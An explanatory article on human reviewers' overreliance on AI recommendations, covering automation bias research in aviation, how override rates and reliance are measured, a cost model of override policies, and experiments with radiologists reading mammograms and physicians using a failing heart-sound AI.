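# Overreliance on AI recommendations by human reviewers, and how override policies shape their decisions

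## How a review works and how overreliance is measured

Overreliance on AI recommendations occurs when a person with the authority to make a decision accepts a machine's wrong recommendation, although they could have known or found out that it was wrong. This can happen wherever software recommends and an employee decides. For example, US pretrial officers see a computed risk assessment before they set a defendant's bail, doctors get suggestions from clinical software, and hiring managers read automated assessments of applicants. Organisations usually keep a person in the process to catch the machine's mistakes. How well that works depends on the person's attention and skill, and also on the organisation's override policy, which is its set of rules on who may depart from a recommendation, what they must write down, who has to approve, and what happens to the reviewer afterwards.

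### From case to outcome

*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) models a review formally as a sequence of steps. An algorithm uses the data it has on a case to produce a recommendation or, in some designs, no recommendation. The reviewer, who sees the recommendation and has the authority to decide, combines it with whatever else they know and makes the decision. An outcome follows, such as whether a patient recovers or a defendant appears in court. The reviewer may know things the algorithm doesn't, such as how the defendant answered questions at the hearing. A reviewer has no basis for improving on the algorithm unless they have such knowledge or better judgment on at least some cases.

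Reviewers have a poor record so far of improving on AI recommendations. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which found that humans and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with the losses concentrated in decision tasks.

An override is a decision that departs from the machine's recommendation. When the choice is yes or no, a reviewer reaches the right answer by accepting a right recommendation or overriding a wrong one. Overriding a right recommendation is underreliance. Accepting a wrong one is overreliance, but only if the reviewer could have known better. This condition matters for blame. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) compares two pilots who follow a faulty navigation instruction. Only the pilot who does so despite visible discrepancies on the flight instruments has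 shown a bias, because the other had nothing available that contradicted the instruction.

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that reliance is an action and trust is an attitude, and that one can occur without the other. For example, a reviewer short of time may follow advice they do not much trust. Automation bias is a tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence, and is one of the causes of overreliance.

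### Errors of commission and omission

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. In 1992 Mosier and colleagues put pilots through a simulated engine fire in which an automated checklist wrongly advised some of them to shut down the engine that was not burning. Jovchevski and colleagues report that 75% of the pilots using the automated checklist followed this advice, while 25% of those using a traditional checklist made the same mistake. *Automation Bias*, a 1998 paper by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, gave the standard definition of the tendency as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and ...". It leads to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss something because the machine did not flag it.

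Commission and omission errors do not correspond exactly to false positives and false negatives, the terms often used in medicine and criminal justice. A false positive reports something that is not there, and a false negative misses something that is. If software labels an abnormal scan as normal and the reader agrees, the result is a false negative, but the error is one of commission because the reader followed wrong advice. An error is an omission in the strict sense only if the software gave no advice.

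Pilots' self-reports were a poor guide to what they did. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the engine display falsely indicated an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other indicators of an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, then stated on a questionnaire that the message alone would not have been enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" confirming cues that had not been present.

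The clearest early measurement comes from an experiment with 80 undergraduates, described in Skitka's *Automation*, a 1998 report to NASA. The students flew a basic simulator, half with a computerised monitoring aid and half with only gauges and a map. The aided group knew that the gauges, unlike the aid, were always accurate. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (about 41%), while the students without the aid missed 0.18 (3%). The aided students also obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%).

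Yet the aided group did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses in 100 against 83.68 without the aid. The aid prevented more errors than it caused, so a high rate of overreliance does not by itself show that a system should be removed. The students also underestimated the aid, guessing that it was about 82% reliable when the true figure was 94%. Errors of both kinds were more common among students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility for monitoring. This fits the explanation that people rely on an aid to save effort better than the explanation that they are in awe of computers.

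### Why an override rate says little

An override rate doesn't show whether reviewers overrode the right recommendations, although it is easy for organisations to measure and many people read it as a sign of how independent reviewers are. Suppose a machine gives 100 yes-or-no recommendations, 10 of them wrong, and two reviewers each override 10, a rate of 10%. One overrides the 10 wrong recommendations and gets all 100 decisions right. The other overrides 10 correct ones, accepts all 10 wrong ones, and gets 80 decisions right.

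| Reviewer | Overrides | Wrong recommendations accepted | Right recommendations overridden | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides exactly the wrong ones | 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 100 |
| Overrides ten right ones | 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 90 | 80 |
| Overrides ten at random (average) | 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 82 |
| Never overrides | 0 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 90 |

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) proves the general result. If a machine is 90% accurate and a reviewer overrides 10% of its recommendations, final accuracy can be anywhere from 80% to 100%. The number of right decisions equals the number of right recommendations, plus correct overrides, minus mistaken ones. A reviewer therefore improves on the machine only if more than half of their overrides are correct. Overriding a good machine at random lowers accuracy, as the third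 row shows. A reviewer who overrides more than 20 of these 100 recommendations cannot beat the machine, because at most 10 overrides can be correct.

So no acceptance rate is right in itself. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of decision support in industrial tasks, lists three tests that researchers use for excessive reliance, and they can disagree. The first is whether the acceptance rate exceeds the machine's accuracy. The reviewer who overrode ten right recommendations passes this test, with 90% acceptance of a machine that is 90% accurate, despite accepting every error. The second is whether the reviewer accepts wrong recommendations more often than right ones. The same reviewer fails this test, having accepted 100% of the wrong recommendations and 89% of the right ones. The third test requires knowing what the reviewer would have decided alone. It compares how often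 people who would have been right follow wrong advice with how often people who would have been wrong follow right advice.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) divides a reviewer's loss into two parts. It compares the actual reviewer with an ideal one who accepts the same share of recommendations but picks the best cases to accept. The gap between the two is the loss from accepting the wrong cases, and the remaining loss comes from accepting too many or too few. In the example, the reviewer with 80 right decisions overrode the ideal number of times, so the entire loss of 20 comes from accepting the wrong cases, and telling that reviewer to override more or less often would not address it.

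At a minimum, then, a study has to report both the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers accepted and the share of right ones that they overrode. Even these rates count all mistakes equally, though a missed cancer is more serious than an unnecessary second scan.

### What the main designs can establish

Measuring either rate requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. In live work, errors may be rare, and the right answer is often discovered late or never. Experimenters therefore deliberately insert wrong recommendations, called planted errors, to see whether reviewers catch them. Skitka's six false instructions were planted errors. This method directly measures how often people follow wrong advice in the test, but not how often they do so at work, where errors come at a different frequency and reviewers face real consequences. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in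 clinical reasoning, gives this caution about a well-known experiment with radiologists and mammograms, in which the "AI" was a simulation.

A count of accepted errors also doesn't show whether the machine caused them, since the reviewer might have made the same mistakes alone on hard cases. To find out, researchers need a no-AI baseline, meaning performance on the same cases without any recommendation. The 41% rate of missed events in Skitka's experiment is strong evidence that the machine contributed, because unaided students missed only 3%. McLaughlin and Spiess explain this comparison using potential decisions. For each case, there is a decision the reviewer would make if the machine recommended yes, another if it recommended no, and another if it recommended nothing. Researchers can observe only one of these at a time, so they have to compare averages across people or cases, and random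 assignment makes that comparison fair.

Researchers can also measure the effect of advice by asking reviewers for a judgment before they see it and again afterward. The first judgment, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which makes eight patterns. In four of them the first judgment and the advice already agree, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that reliance cannot be inferred in such cases. In the other four, the reviewer keeps a right answer despite wrong advice, switches from a right answer to a wrong one, switches from a wrong answer to a right one, or keeps a wrong answer despite right advice. A switch from right to wrong, called a harmful switch, is the most direct evidence that a recommendation misled the reviewer.

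Some researchers reserve the word overreliance for harmful switches, where a reviewer abandons a right answer for a wrong recommendation. For example, a reviewer who receives ten wrong recommendations might have first judged six of the cases correctly and four incorrectly. The reviewer then switches on three of the six and keeps the four wrong answers. Under the broad definition, the reviewer accepted seven of ten wrong recommendations, or 70%. Under the narrow one, the reviewer made three harmful switches in six opportunities, or 50%. Both figures are correct, so a reader who compares 70% from one study with 50% from another may be comparing identical behaviour. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found the field split almost evenly between these approaches. Several studies also reported an agreement fraction (how often the final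 decision matches the advice) or a switch fraction (how often people change their first answer), neither of which takes account of whether the advice was right.

In before-and-after designs, people may anchor on their own first guess, as Schoeffer and colleagues point out. These designs also differ from many real jobs, where the recommendation is on the screen from the start. Earlier experiments found that people follow recommendations more when they see them at once than when they first commit to a provisional judgment, so before-and-after designs probably understate deference in such workplaces. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this design, and 20 tested lay people rather than professionals.

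All these counts assume that a recommendation is clearly right or wrong. For numerical estimates, researchers can use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, divided by the distance between the two. Someone who starts at 40, is advised 60 and settles on 55 has a weight of 0.75. Reliance is harder to measure in long exchanges with a language model because, as Ibrahim and colleagues observe, a user may adopt one part of an answer and reject another over many turns, with no single moment of acceptance to count.

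None of this tests an override policy, but researchers can do so by randomly assigning reviewers to different rules. A difference in overrides between the groups can then be attributed to the rule. Skitka's second experiment did this on a small scale with 144 students. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction did not change the number of errors, and neither did adding a second crew member. Training that explained the two kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.84 of six under ordinary training to 2.59, but did not change omission errors.

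The 1998 study of pilots shows why randomisation matters. Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on some pilots, and it had no significant effect. But pilots who reported feeling accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors. Careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable, so the second finding alone doesn't show that holding pilots accountable works.

When researchers cannot randomise, they may be able to use a natural experiment, in which a law or software update changes the rule for some reviewers at a date or boundary unrelated to the cases they handle. Such studies observe working professionals making decisions with real stakes, which laboratory studies mostly lack. Their conclusions depend on nothing else relevant having changed at the same time. They can show that a policy made reviewers defer more to the recommendations, but they tend not to show whether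 the recommendations were right, which leaves open how much of the increase was overreliance. For example, when a judge detains a defendant, nobody finds out what the defendant would have done if released.

### A simple model of the decision to override

Policies can change decisions without changing what reviewers notice or believe. A small model with invented numbers shows how. Let *p* be the reviewer's own probability that the recommendation is wrong. Let *F* be the reviewer's personal loss from following wrong advice, and *O* the personal loss from overriding right advice. Let *k* be the override burden, meaning the time, paperwork, approval or penalty that comes with an override, whether or not it was right.

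Following the recommendation has an expected cost of *pF*. Overriding it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*O* + *k*. The reviewer does better to override when the first is larger than the second, which rearranges to

*p* > (*O* + *k*) / (*F* + *O*).

With *F* = *O* = 10 and *k* = 0, the threshold is 10/20, or 0.5, and the reviewer overrides whenever the machine is more likely wrong than right. If overriding also requires filling in a form and persuading a supervisor, so that *k* = 4, the threshold rises to 14/20, or 0.7. A reviewer who thinks there is a 60% chance that the machine is wrong will still follow it.

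Cover, the protection from blame that a reviewer gains by following the recommendation, can have the same effect without any paperwork. If cover reduces *F* from 10 to 4 and *k* is zero, the threshold is 10/14, or about 0.71. The two changes also compound. With *F* = 4 and *k* = 4, the threshold is 14/14, or 1, so the reviewer has no reason to override even when certain that the machine is wrong.

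McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, derive the same threshold formula for a flat penalty on deviating, and note that a decision-maker may then follow advice they know to be mistaken. Their main model adds the penalty only to deviations that turn out badly, which here means a larger *O*. Raising *O* to 20 while *F* stays at 10 moves the threshold to 20/30, about 0.67, but no increase in *O* can raise it to 1, so a reviewer who is certain the recommendation is wrong will still override it. A penalty on every override can stop even that reviewer from overriding.

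They mention audits and malpractice rules as real sources of such penalties. Under those rules, a doctor whose patient was harmed must show that the treatment followed accepted practice. A performance target can have the same effect, as with the 1% target that tied insurance case managers to an algorithm's predicted length of stay. People may also feel worse about an error if they made it against advice, even when no institution penalizes them.

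Policies can also increase underreliance. If an organisation punishes reviewers heavily for following wrong advice, so that *F* = 20 with *O* = 10 and *k* = 0, the threshold falls to one third. Reviewers will then override many recommendations that they think are probably right.

A reviewer can therefore defer knowingly, without any lapse of attention. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which people never look at the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they are aware of it but still follow the machine. They attribute the strong form to misplaced trust. The model adds a case that involves no trust, in which the reviewer has looked at the evidence and thinks the machine is probably wrong, but follows it because overriding is too burdensome. Counting accepted errors does not distinguish these reviewers, though a recorded first judgment or a private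 estimate of *p* would help. The remedies also differ, since training in vigilance does not help a reviewer who has already seen the mistake.

The model takes *p* as given, but in practice reviewers have to work it out by opening the file or looking at the scan again. Checking is worthwhile for them only if it might raise *p* above the threshold. Fewer checks will do so at a threshold of 0.7 than at 0.5, and none will at 1. Making overrides very burdensome can therefore also lead reviewers to stop checking, which an observer would find hard to distinguish from ordinary inattention.

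## Radiologists given wrong AI suggestions on mammograms

Several of the most direct measurements of overreliance among professionals come from radiologists reading mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast. Radiologists record their findings on a common scale, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS). Category 1 means the mammogram shows nothing abnormal, and category 2 means it shows something clearly benign. Women in both categories return to routine screening. Category 3, probably benign, usually leads to another image some months later. Categories 4 (suspicious) and 5 (highly suggestive of cancer) normally lead to a biopsy. A category is not a diagnosis, as the Radiological Society of North America notes in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, but doctors use it to decide what to do next. Putting a category 2 mammogram in category 1 therefore changes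 nothing for the patient, but putting a category 4 mammogram in category 2 may leave a cancer untreated.

### A sham AI with 12 wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with the help of a sham AI system that they believed was real. The interface appeared to analyse each image, then displayed a BI-RADS category and a heat map that readers could switch off. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

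The researchers divided the readers by experience. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* gives each group's size and average time spent reading mammograms.

| Group | Readers | Average mammography experience | Correct category, right suggestion | Correct category, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
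| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 129.6 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups hardly differed in accuracy when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, inexperienced readers correctly categorized two or three of the 12 mammograms on average, and very experienced readers five or six. Across all 40 test cases, these rates imply about 25 correct answers for an inexperienced reader and 28 or 29 for a very experienced one, compared with 28 for the sham system, which was deliberately wrong on 12.

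When the AI's suggestion was wrong, readers' error rates may overstate how often they accepted it, because a reader could reject the suggestion and still choose another wrong BI-RADS category. The inexperienced readers erred in 80.2% of these cases, so they accepted the wrong suggestion in at most that share. When the suggestion was right, any reader who gave a wrong category had overridden it, and all three groups did so in roughly a fifth of cases.

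Inexperienced readers rated the system's accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own skill at two out of ten. They were also the most likely to follow the system when it suggested too high a category, with an average bias score of 4.0, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced ones. Dratsch and colleagues worried that radiologists who come to trust an AI might "stop critically engaging with the AI results and start mindlessly following them" (quoted in Health Imaging's *How 'mindlessly' following AI guidance impacts radiologist performance*). The results are consistent with this worry, but the experiment cannot show that trust was the cause, because every reader saw the ten correct suggestions first and there was no comparison group that began with mixed suggestions.

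Dratsch suggested that systems display their confidence in each output, that users learn how the system produces its outputs, and that hospitals make readers feel accountable for their decisions. The experiment tested none of these measures. Accountability had no significant effect when Mosier and colleagues imposed it on pilots.

### The missing baseline

In October 2023, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and Michael Atalay of Brown University objected in a letter to the journal *Radiology* that the experiment had no baseline without AI. The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown researchers study effects of AI on radiologist performance* quotes Baird as saying that the study "can't show causation, because they forgot to have them read it without AI".

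The objection matters because the gap between 79.7% and 19.8% could have three sources. Wrong suggestions may have misled readers on the 12 cases, right suggestions may have helped them on the others, and the 12 cases may have been harder. As an invented example, suppose inexperienced readers working alone would have correctly rated 60% of the other cases and 45% of the 12. Right suggestions would then account for about 20 points of the 60-point gap, harder cases for 15, and wrong suggestions for only 25.

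Diagnostic Imaging reports that Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged in their paper that they did not compare AI-aided reading with unaided reading. *Augmentation or erosion?* still credits the study with strong internal validity because the same readers saw both right and wrong suggestions. That design rules out differences between readers as an explanation for the results, but not differences between mammograms. The experienced readers' better performance doesn't settle whether the AI suggestions caused the results either, because experts would outperform novices on hard cases even without AI.

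### Cancers that a commercial AI missed

For *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) recruited ten readers with a median of 14 years' experience from the breast screening programme of Britain's National Health Service (NHS). To provide the missing baseline, the readers first interpreted 60 mammograms without AI while cameras tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with a commercial system made by Lunit, which marks suspicious regions and scores them from 0 to 100. The system displayed every region with a score of at least 10.

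The researchers selected cases on which the AI was often wrong. It missed the cancer in 14 cases and raised a false alarm on 14 normal mammograms. It correctly marked a cancer in 26 cases and left six normal mammograms unmarked.

On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers to five or six. The mammograms were the same, so harder cases cannot explain the drop. The errors resemble those of Skitka's students, who missed many of the events that their aid failed to flag. The radiologists missed far more without help than the students did, but they still did considerably worse with an AI that missed the cancers.

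The order of the rounds is harder to rule out as an explanation. All the readers did the unaided round first, so any other change over the six weeks would look like an effect of the AI. For example, readers who had become less inclined to recall women for further tests would find fewer cancers and raise fewer false alarms, and both happened. The eye-tracking data are some evidence against this. Taib and colleagues, quoted in Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), say the readers' visual search changed only when the AI was wrong. A general change in habits should have affected the other cases too, although these included only six normal mammograms that the AI had correctly left unmarked.

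### What the readers looked at

On the cancers that the AI missed, eye tracking showed that readers made 0.44 fixations (brief pauses of the eye on one spot) per second with AI, down from 0.47 without it. Taib and colleagues interpret this as reduced search effort that led readers to overlook the lesions.

However, the difference is only about one fixation fewer out of 14 over a 30-second reading, so less searching may be only part of the reason for a 32-point loss of sensitivity. A reader can also look straight at a tumour and dismiss it because the AI has not marked it, which is the strong form of automation bias in Jovchevski and colleagues' terms. Researchers cannot distinguish this from a failure to look using an average fixation rate. They would need to know whether each reader's eyes rested on the tumour and for how long.

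*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists with AI support detected breast cancer more accurately, while looking longer at suspicious areas and spending less time on other tissue. Concentrating on fewer areas helps when the cancer is in one of them, but is dangerous when the AI has left the cancer unmarked.

### False alarms

Readers did better with the AI even when it raised false alarms. On the 14 normal mammograms that the AI wrongly marked, median specificity, the share of normal cases that readers correctly cleared, rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. The low starting figure indicates that these mammograms looked suspicious to people as well. In one example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers wrongly marked a region when working alone,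 but only two did with the AI, even though it had placed three marks on the images, with scores of 35, 35 and 10.

Readers may have taken a score of 35 out of 100 to mean that the region was probably harmless. The average fixation on the false-alarm cases also shortened slightly, from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds, and Taib and colleagues describe "a quicker, more superficial review" of the false marks. This did no harm in these cases because there was no cancer to find, but it would be harmful if readers reviewed correct marks the same way.

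Experience probably helped too. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. Among moderately experienced readers it fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, and among very experienced readers it stayed at 63.3%. Dratsch and colleagues likewise found that experienced readers resisted suggestions that were too high. Taib's readers were also experienced, yet they missed many more cancers when the AI gave no warning, so experience may protect radiologists better against false marks than against missing ones.

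Taib and colleagues recommend that manufacturers set their systems to miss as few cancers as possible, because readers can dismiss false alarms. But lowering the score at which a mark appears produces more marks, which take time to check. Median reading time was 25 seconds for mammograms without marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more. The researchers therefore add that any change should not increase the number of marks. To miss fewer cancers without adding marks, manufacturers would need a more accurate system.

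### Second readers who checked the AI more closely

Many screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an AI replaces the first radiologist. They used mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Four radiologists acted as second readers and could confirm or dismiss the first reader's marks or add their own. For each case, the researchers randomly chose whether the first reader was an AI or a human and, separately, whether to reveal which it was. At least one author is affiliated with Hera-MI, the company that makes the AI.

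Second readers corrected wrong AI reads more often than wrong human ones. Controlling for whether the first read was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after an AI read than after a human one. The difference came mainly from false alarms, which second readers were more likely to dismiss when they came from the AI.

This may mean that radiologists are more sceptical of machines, but the AI's mistakes may also have been easier to recognise. Controlling for whether the first read was correct does not account for how easy its errors were to spot. Second readers rejected 63% of the AI's false alarms about benign macrocalcifications, which are coarse calcium deposits, but only 21% of those about benign masses.

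The random disclosure provides better evidence of scepticism. When second readers knew that the first reader was an AI, they corrected its errors in 19.1% of cases, compared with 13.6% when they did not know. By contrast, *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

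Preparation may explain some of the difference from Dratsch's result. Sossavi and colleagues gave their second readers 30 minutes of practice and a page describing the AI's accuracy and common failures, while Dratsch's readers began with ten correct suggestions. This is a guess, because neither experiment varied the preparation.

The second readers were still far from independent. With AI and human first readers combined, they let 233 of 446 wrong reads stand (52%) and overturned 68 of 1,314 right ones (5%). They did worst on missed cancers, leaving 32 of 52 undetected. The experiment never had them read without seeing a first read, so it does not show how many of these errors they would have made anyway.

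Despite the extra scrutiny, final decisions were correct less often when the first reader was an AI (80.8% of cases) than when it was a radiologist (85.0%). The AI detected about as many cancers as the human first readers but raised more false alarms, and second readers removed only some of them.

The radiologists also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, mostly small masses or subtle asymmetries, but none that a human first reader had marked. This is underreliance, the harm that a habit of reviewing AI marks superficially could cause. Knowing that a mark came from the AI cannot fully explain these dismissals, because six of the 13 happened when the researchers had concealed who made the first read. Sossavi and colleagues also cite evidence from a Swedish screening trial that radiologists meeting to discuss doubtful cases gave less weight to an AI's marks than to a colleague's.

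### Residents who followed the AI on what to do next

Wrong advice can affect how a radiologist categorises a finding without affecting the treatment they choose, or the reverse. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, asked 20 radiology residents to make both decisions. The residents read 15 fictional cases that described the patient and the imaging findings, but saw no images. ChatGPT wrote the cases and two radiologists checked them. Each case came with a risk of cancer, presented as an AI estimate, and a short interpretation. For every case, some residents saw an estimate that agreed with the experts and others saw one that was wrong by at least 33 percentage points.

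Wrong AI estimates barely affected the ten residents at an advanced stage of training. They chose the right next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening, in 90.7% of cases with a right estimate and 89.3% with a wrong one. Among the ten early-stage residents, the figure fell from 77.3% to 45.3% overall and from 92% to 48% on cancer cases. Harder cases cannot explain the fall, since each case appeared with both a right and a wrong estimate. But part of Bernstein's objection still applies. No resident worked without an AI estimate, so the fall combines the harm from wrong estimates with the help from right ones.

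When the AI's estimate was wrong, residents still placed the case in the right BI-RADS group 93 times. In 18 of these cases (19.4%), they then chose the next step that matched the AI's error. A study that recorded only the category would have counted those 18 cases as successful resistance to bad advice. Residents chose the wrong category but the right next step in 4.3% of evaluations.

When the AI's estimates were right, early-stage residents put only 44% of the cancer cases in the right group but chose the right next step in 92% of them. Here too, they seem to have based their treatment decisions more on the AI than on their own reading.

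Dusunceli Atman and colleagues call this a delegation of responsibility, in which trainees use the AI's estimate for reassurance. The residents did distrust the wrong estimates, rating their confidence in them at a median of 2 out of 5, compared with 4 for the right ones. In the model of override costs, a resident who distrusts an estimate may still defer if overriding it feels risky, and refusing a biopsy feels riskier than choosing a number on a scale. That explanation is speculative, because nobody faced real consequences in this experiment. The residents may also have been unsure what each category requires.

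Residents reading real mammograms changed their assessments less. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) had ten residents interpret images first without AI and then with it. According to figures cited by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, residents changed the final category in 9.7% of readings with AI, and their confidence changed in 19.2%. When only confidence changed, residents cited trust in the AI 83.4% of the time, rather than a re-examined finding, which means they became surer without new evidence from the image.

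### Error rates in experiments and in screening

Researchers fill these test sets with cancers and AI errors because a representative sample would contain too few of either. Two thirds of Taib's cases were cancers, compared with about 0.4% of women in a North American screening population, according to Wolfe, a Harvard professor of ophthalmology and radiology quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025). The AI was wrong on 30% of Dratsch's test cases and 47% of Taib's.

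Real systems are wrong much less often overall, but they miss many cancers. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated a Google system on 115,973 NHS mammograms, counting cancers that emerged over the following 39 months. The AI detected 54.1% of them, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, and correctly cleared 94.3% of women without cancer. These figures imply that for every 1,000 women, about 17 of whom had cancer, the AI missed about eight cancers and raised about 56 false alarms, an overall error rate of about 6%. Many of the missed cancers would have been invisible or very faint on the original image, so readers would not have found most of them alone either.

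The unrealistic error rates could distort the results in either direction. Readers who repeatedly notice an AI's mistakes may become wary, so the experiments may understate how much readers defer to a system that is nearly always right. Low prevalence could add to this understatement, since Wolfe notes that people miss more targets as targets become rarer. But the experiments may also overstate deference, because laboratory readers know that no patient depends on them, and Taib's readers had little experience of working with AI. The 32-point loss is good evidence that an AI's failure to flag a cancer can mislead experienced readers, but it is not an estimate of how many cancers they miss because of AI in clinics.

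The net effect of an AI also depends on the cancers it helps readers find. In Taib's test set, a 32-point drop in detection of the 14 cancers the AI missed amounts to about 4.5 fewer cancers found per reader. The AI would offset that loss if it raised detection of the 26 cancers it marked by about 17 points.

The best evidence so far from real screening is favourable. A Swedish trial called MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported reading or standard double reading. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the AI-supported readers detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 under standard reading, with 44% less reading work. If they had overlooked many cancers that the AI missed, more cancers should have surfaced between screening rounds. The rate was slightly lower, at 1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76, though the difference could be due to chance. The trial compared the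 two methods overall and did not isolate the cases where the AI was wrong, so overreliance may still have delayed some women's diagnoses.

Results from one trial of one system may not hold elsewhere. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, writes that American clinics widely adopted an earlier generation of computer-aided detection for mammograms, but later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the expected benefit. Pesapane attributes this partly to how radiologists read alongside the software, and advises trainees to read the mammogram themselves before opening the AI's output.

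## Physicians using a heart-sound AI that became unreliable

An AI that has worked well for months can start to fail because of a software fault, faulty inputs or a change in the mix of patients. Hospitals that keep a doctor in the process expect the doctor to notice. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested this expectation with 48 participants and an AI that classified heart sounds. The paper refers to all 48 as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and only 11 were experienced doctors.

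Participants classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal and could listen to each one as often as they liked. In the instructions, the researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. The researchers edited the AI's recommendations to be less accurate with each block of ten recordings. In the last block, where every recommendation was wrong, they also paired each sound with the visual display of a different recording, as a further sign of malfunction.

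| Block | AI accuracy | AI errors | Accuracy of participants' final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 false positive | 81.5% |
| 2 | 60% | 3 false positives, 1 false negative | Above 60%, below unassisted accuracy |
| 3 | 50% | 3 false positives, 2 false negatives | Above 50%, below unassisted accuracy |
| 4 | 0% | 5 false positives, 5 false negatives | 58.3%, below unassisted accuracy |

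The unassisted accuracy comes from the half of participants who judged each recording before seeing the AI's recommendation. It did not change significantly across the blocks, so harder recordings probably do not explain the fall. From the second block on, participants would apparently have done better without the AI.

In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants made a mistake only when they accepted its recommendation. They accepted about 42% of these wrong recommendations, which is a direct measure of overreliance. In the first block, participants showed some underreliance. They scored 81.5% with an AI that was 90% accurate, so they must have overridden at least about one in ten of its correct recommendations.

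Only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned the AI's decline unprompted after the experiment, and 18 (37.5%) mentioned it when the researchers asked about changes in the system. Average trust in the AI, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell only from 3.40 in the first block to 3.03 in the last.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

The experiment also tested a popular remedy called cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick acceptance to make people think a case through. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve this purpose. In Schlicker and colleagues' version, the reviewer had to commit to a judgment before seeing the AI's.

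There was good reason to expect this to help, because people who see the AI's answer first may anchor on it and listen for sounds that confirm it. If they decide first, they have their own reading of the evidence, and a disagreement with the AI is a sign that something needs another look. In earlier experiments, Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, though users found the stricter versions less pleasant.

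Schlicker and colleagues randomly assigned 24 participants to decide first and 24 to see the AI's recommendation first. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. In the last block, the decide-first group was right on 52.1% of recordings and the AI-first group on 64.6%. Half of the recordings were normal, so 52% is close to chance. Because the AI was always wrong in this block, the decide-first group's loss of accuracy between first and final judgments came from harmful switches, in which a person abandons a right answer for a wrong one.

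The researchers calculated that 48 participants would give them an 80% chance of detecting a fairly small difference in how the two groups changed across the blocks, and they found a significant one. But the size of the gap in the last block is uncertain, because each group had only 24 people and their scores varied widely. The published means and standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval for the effect of deciding first that runs from about 27 percentage points worse to 2 points better. This is good evidence against a large benefit when an AI fails completely, but weak evidence that deciding first does harm.

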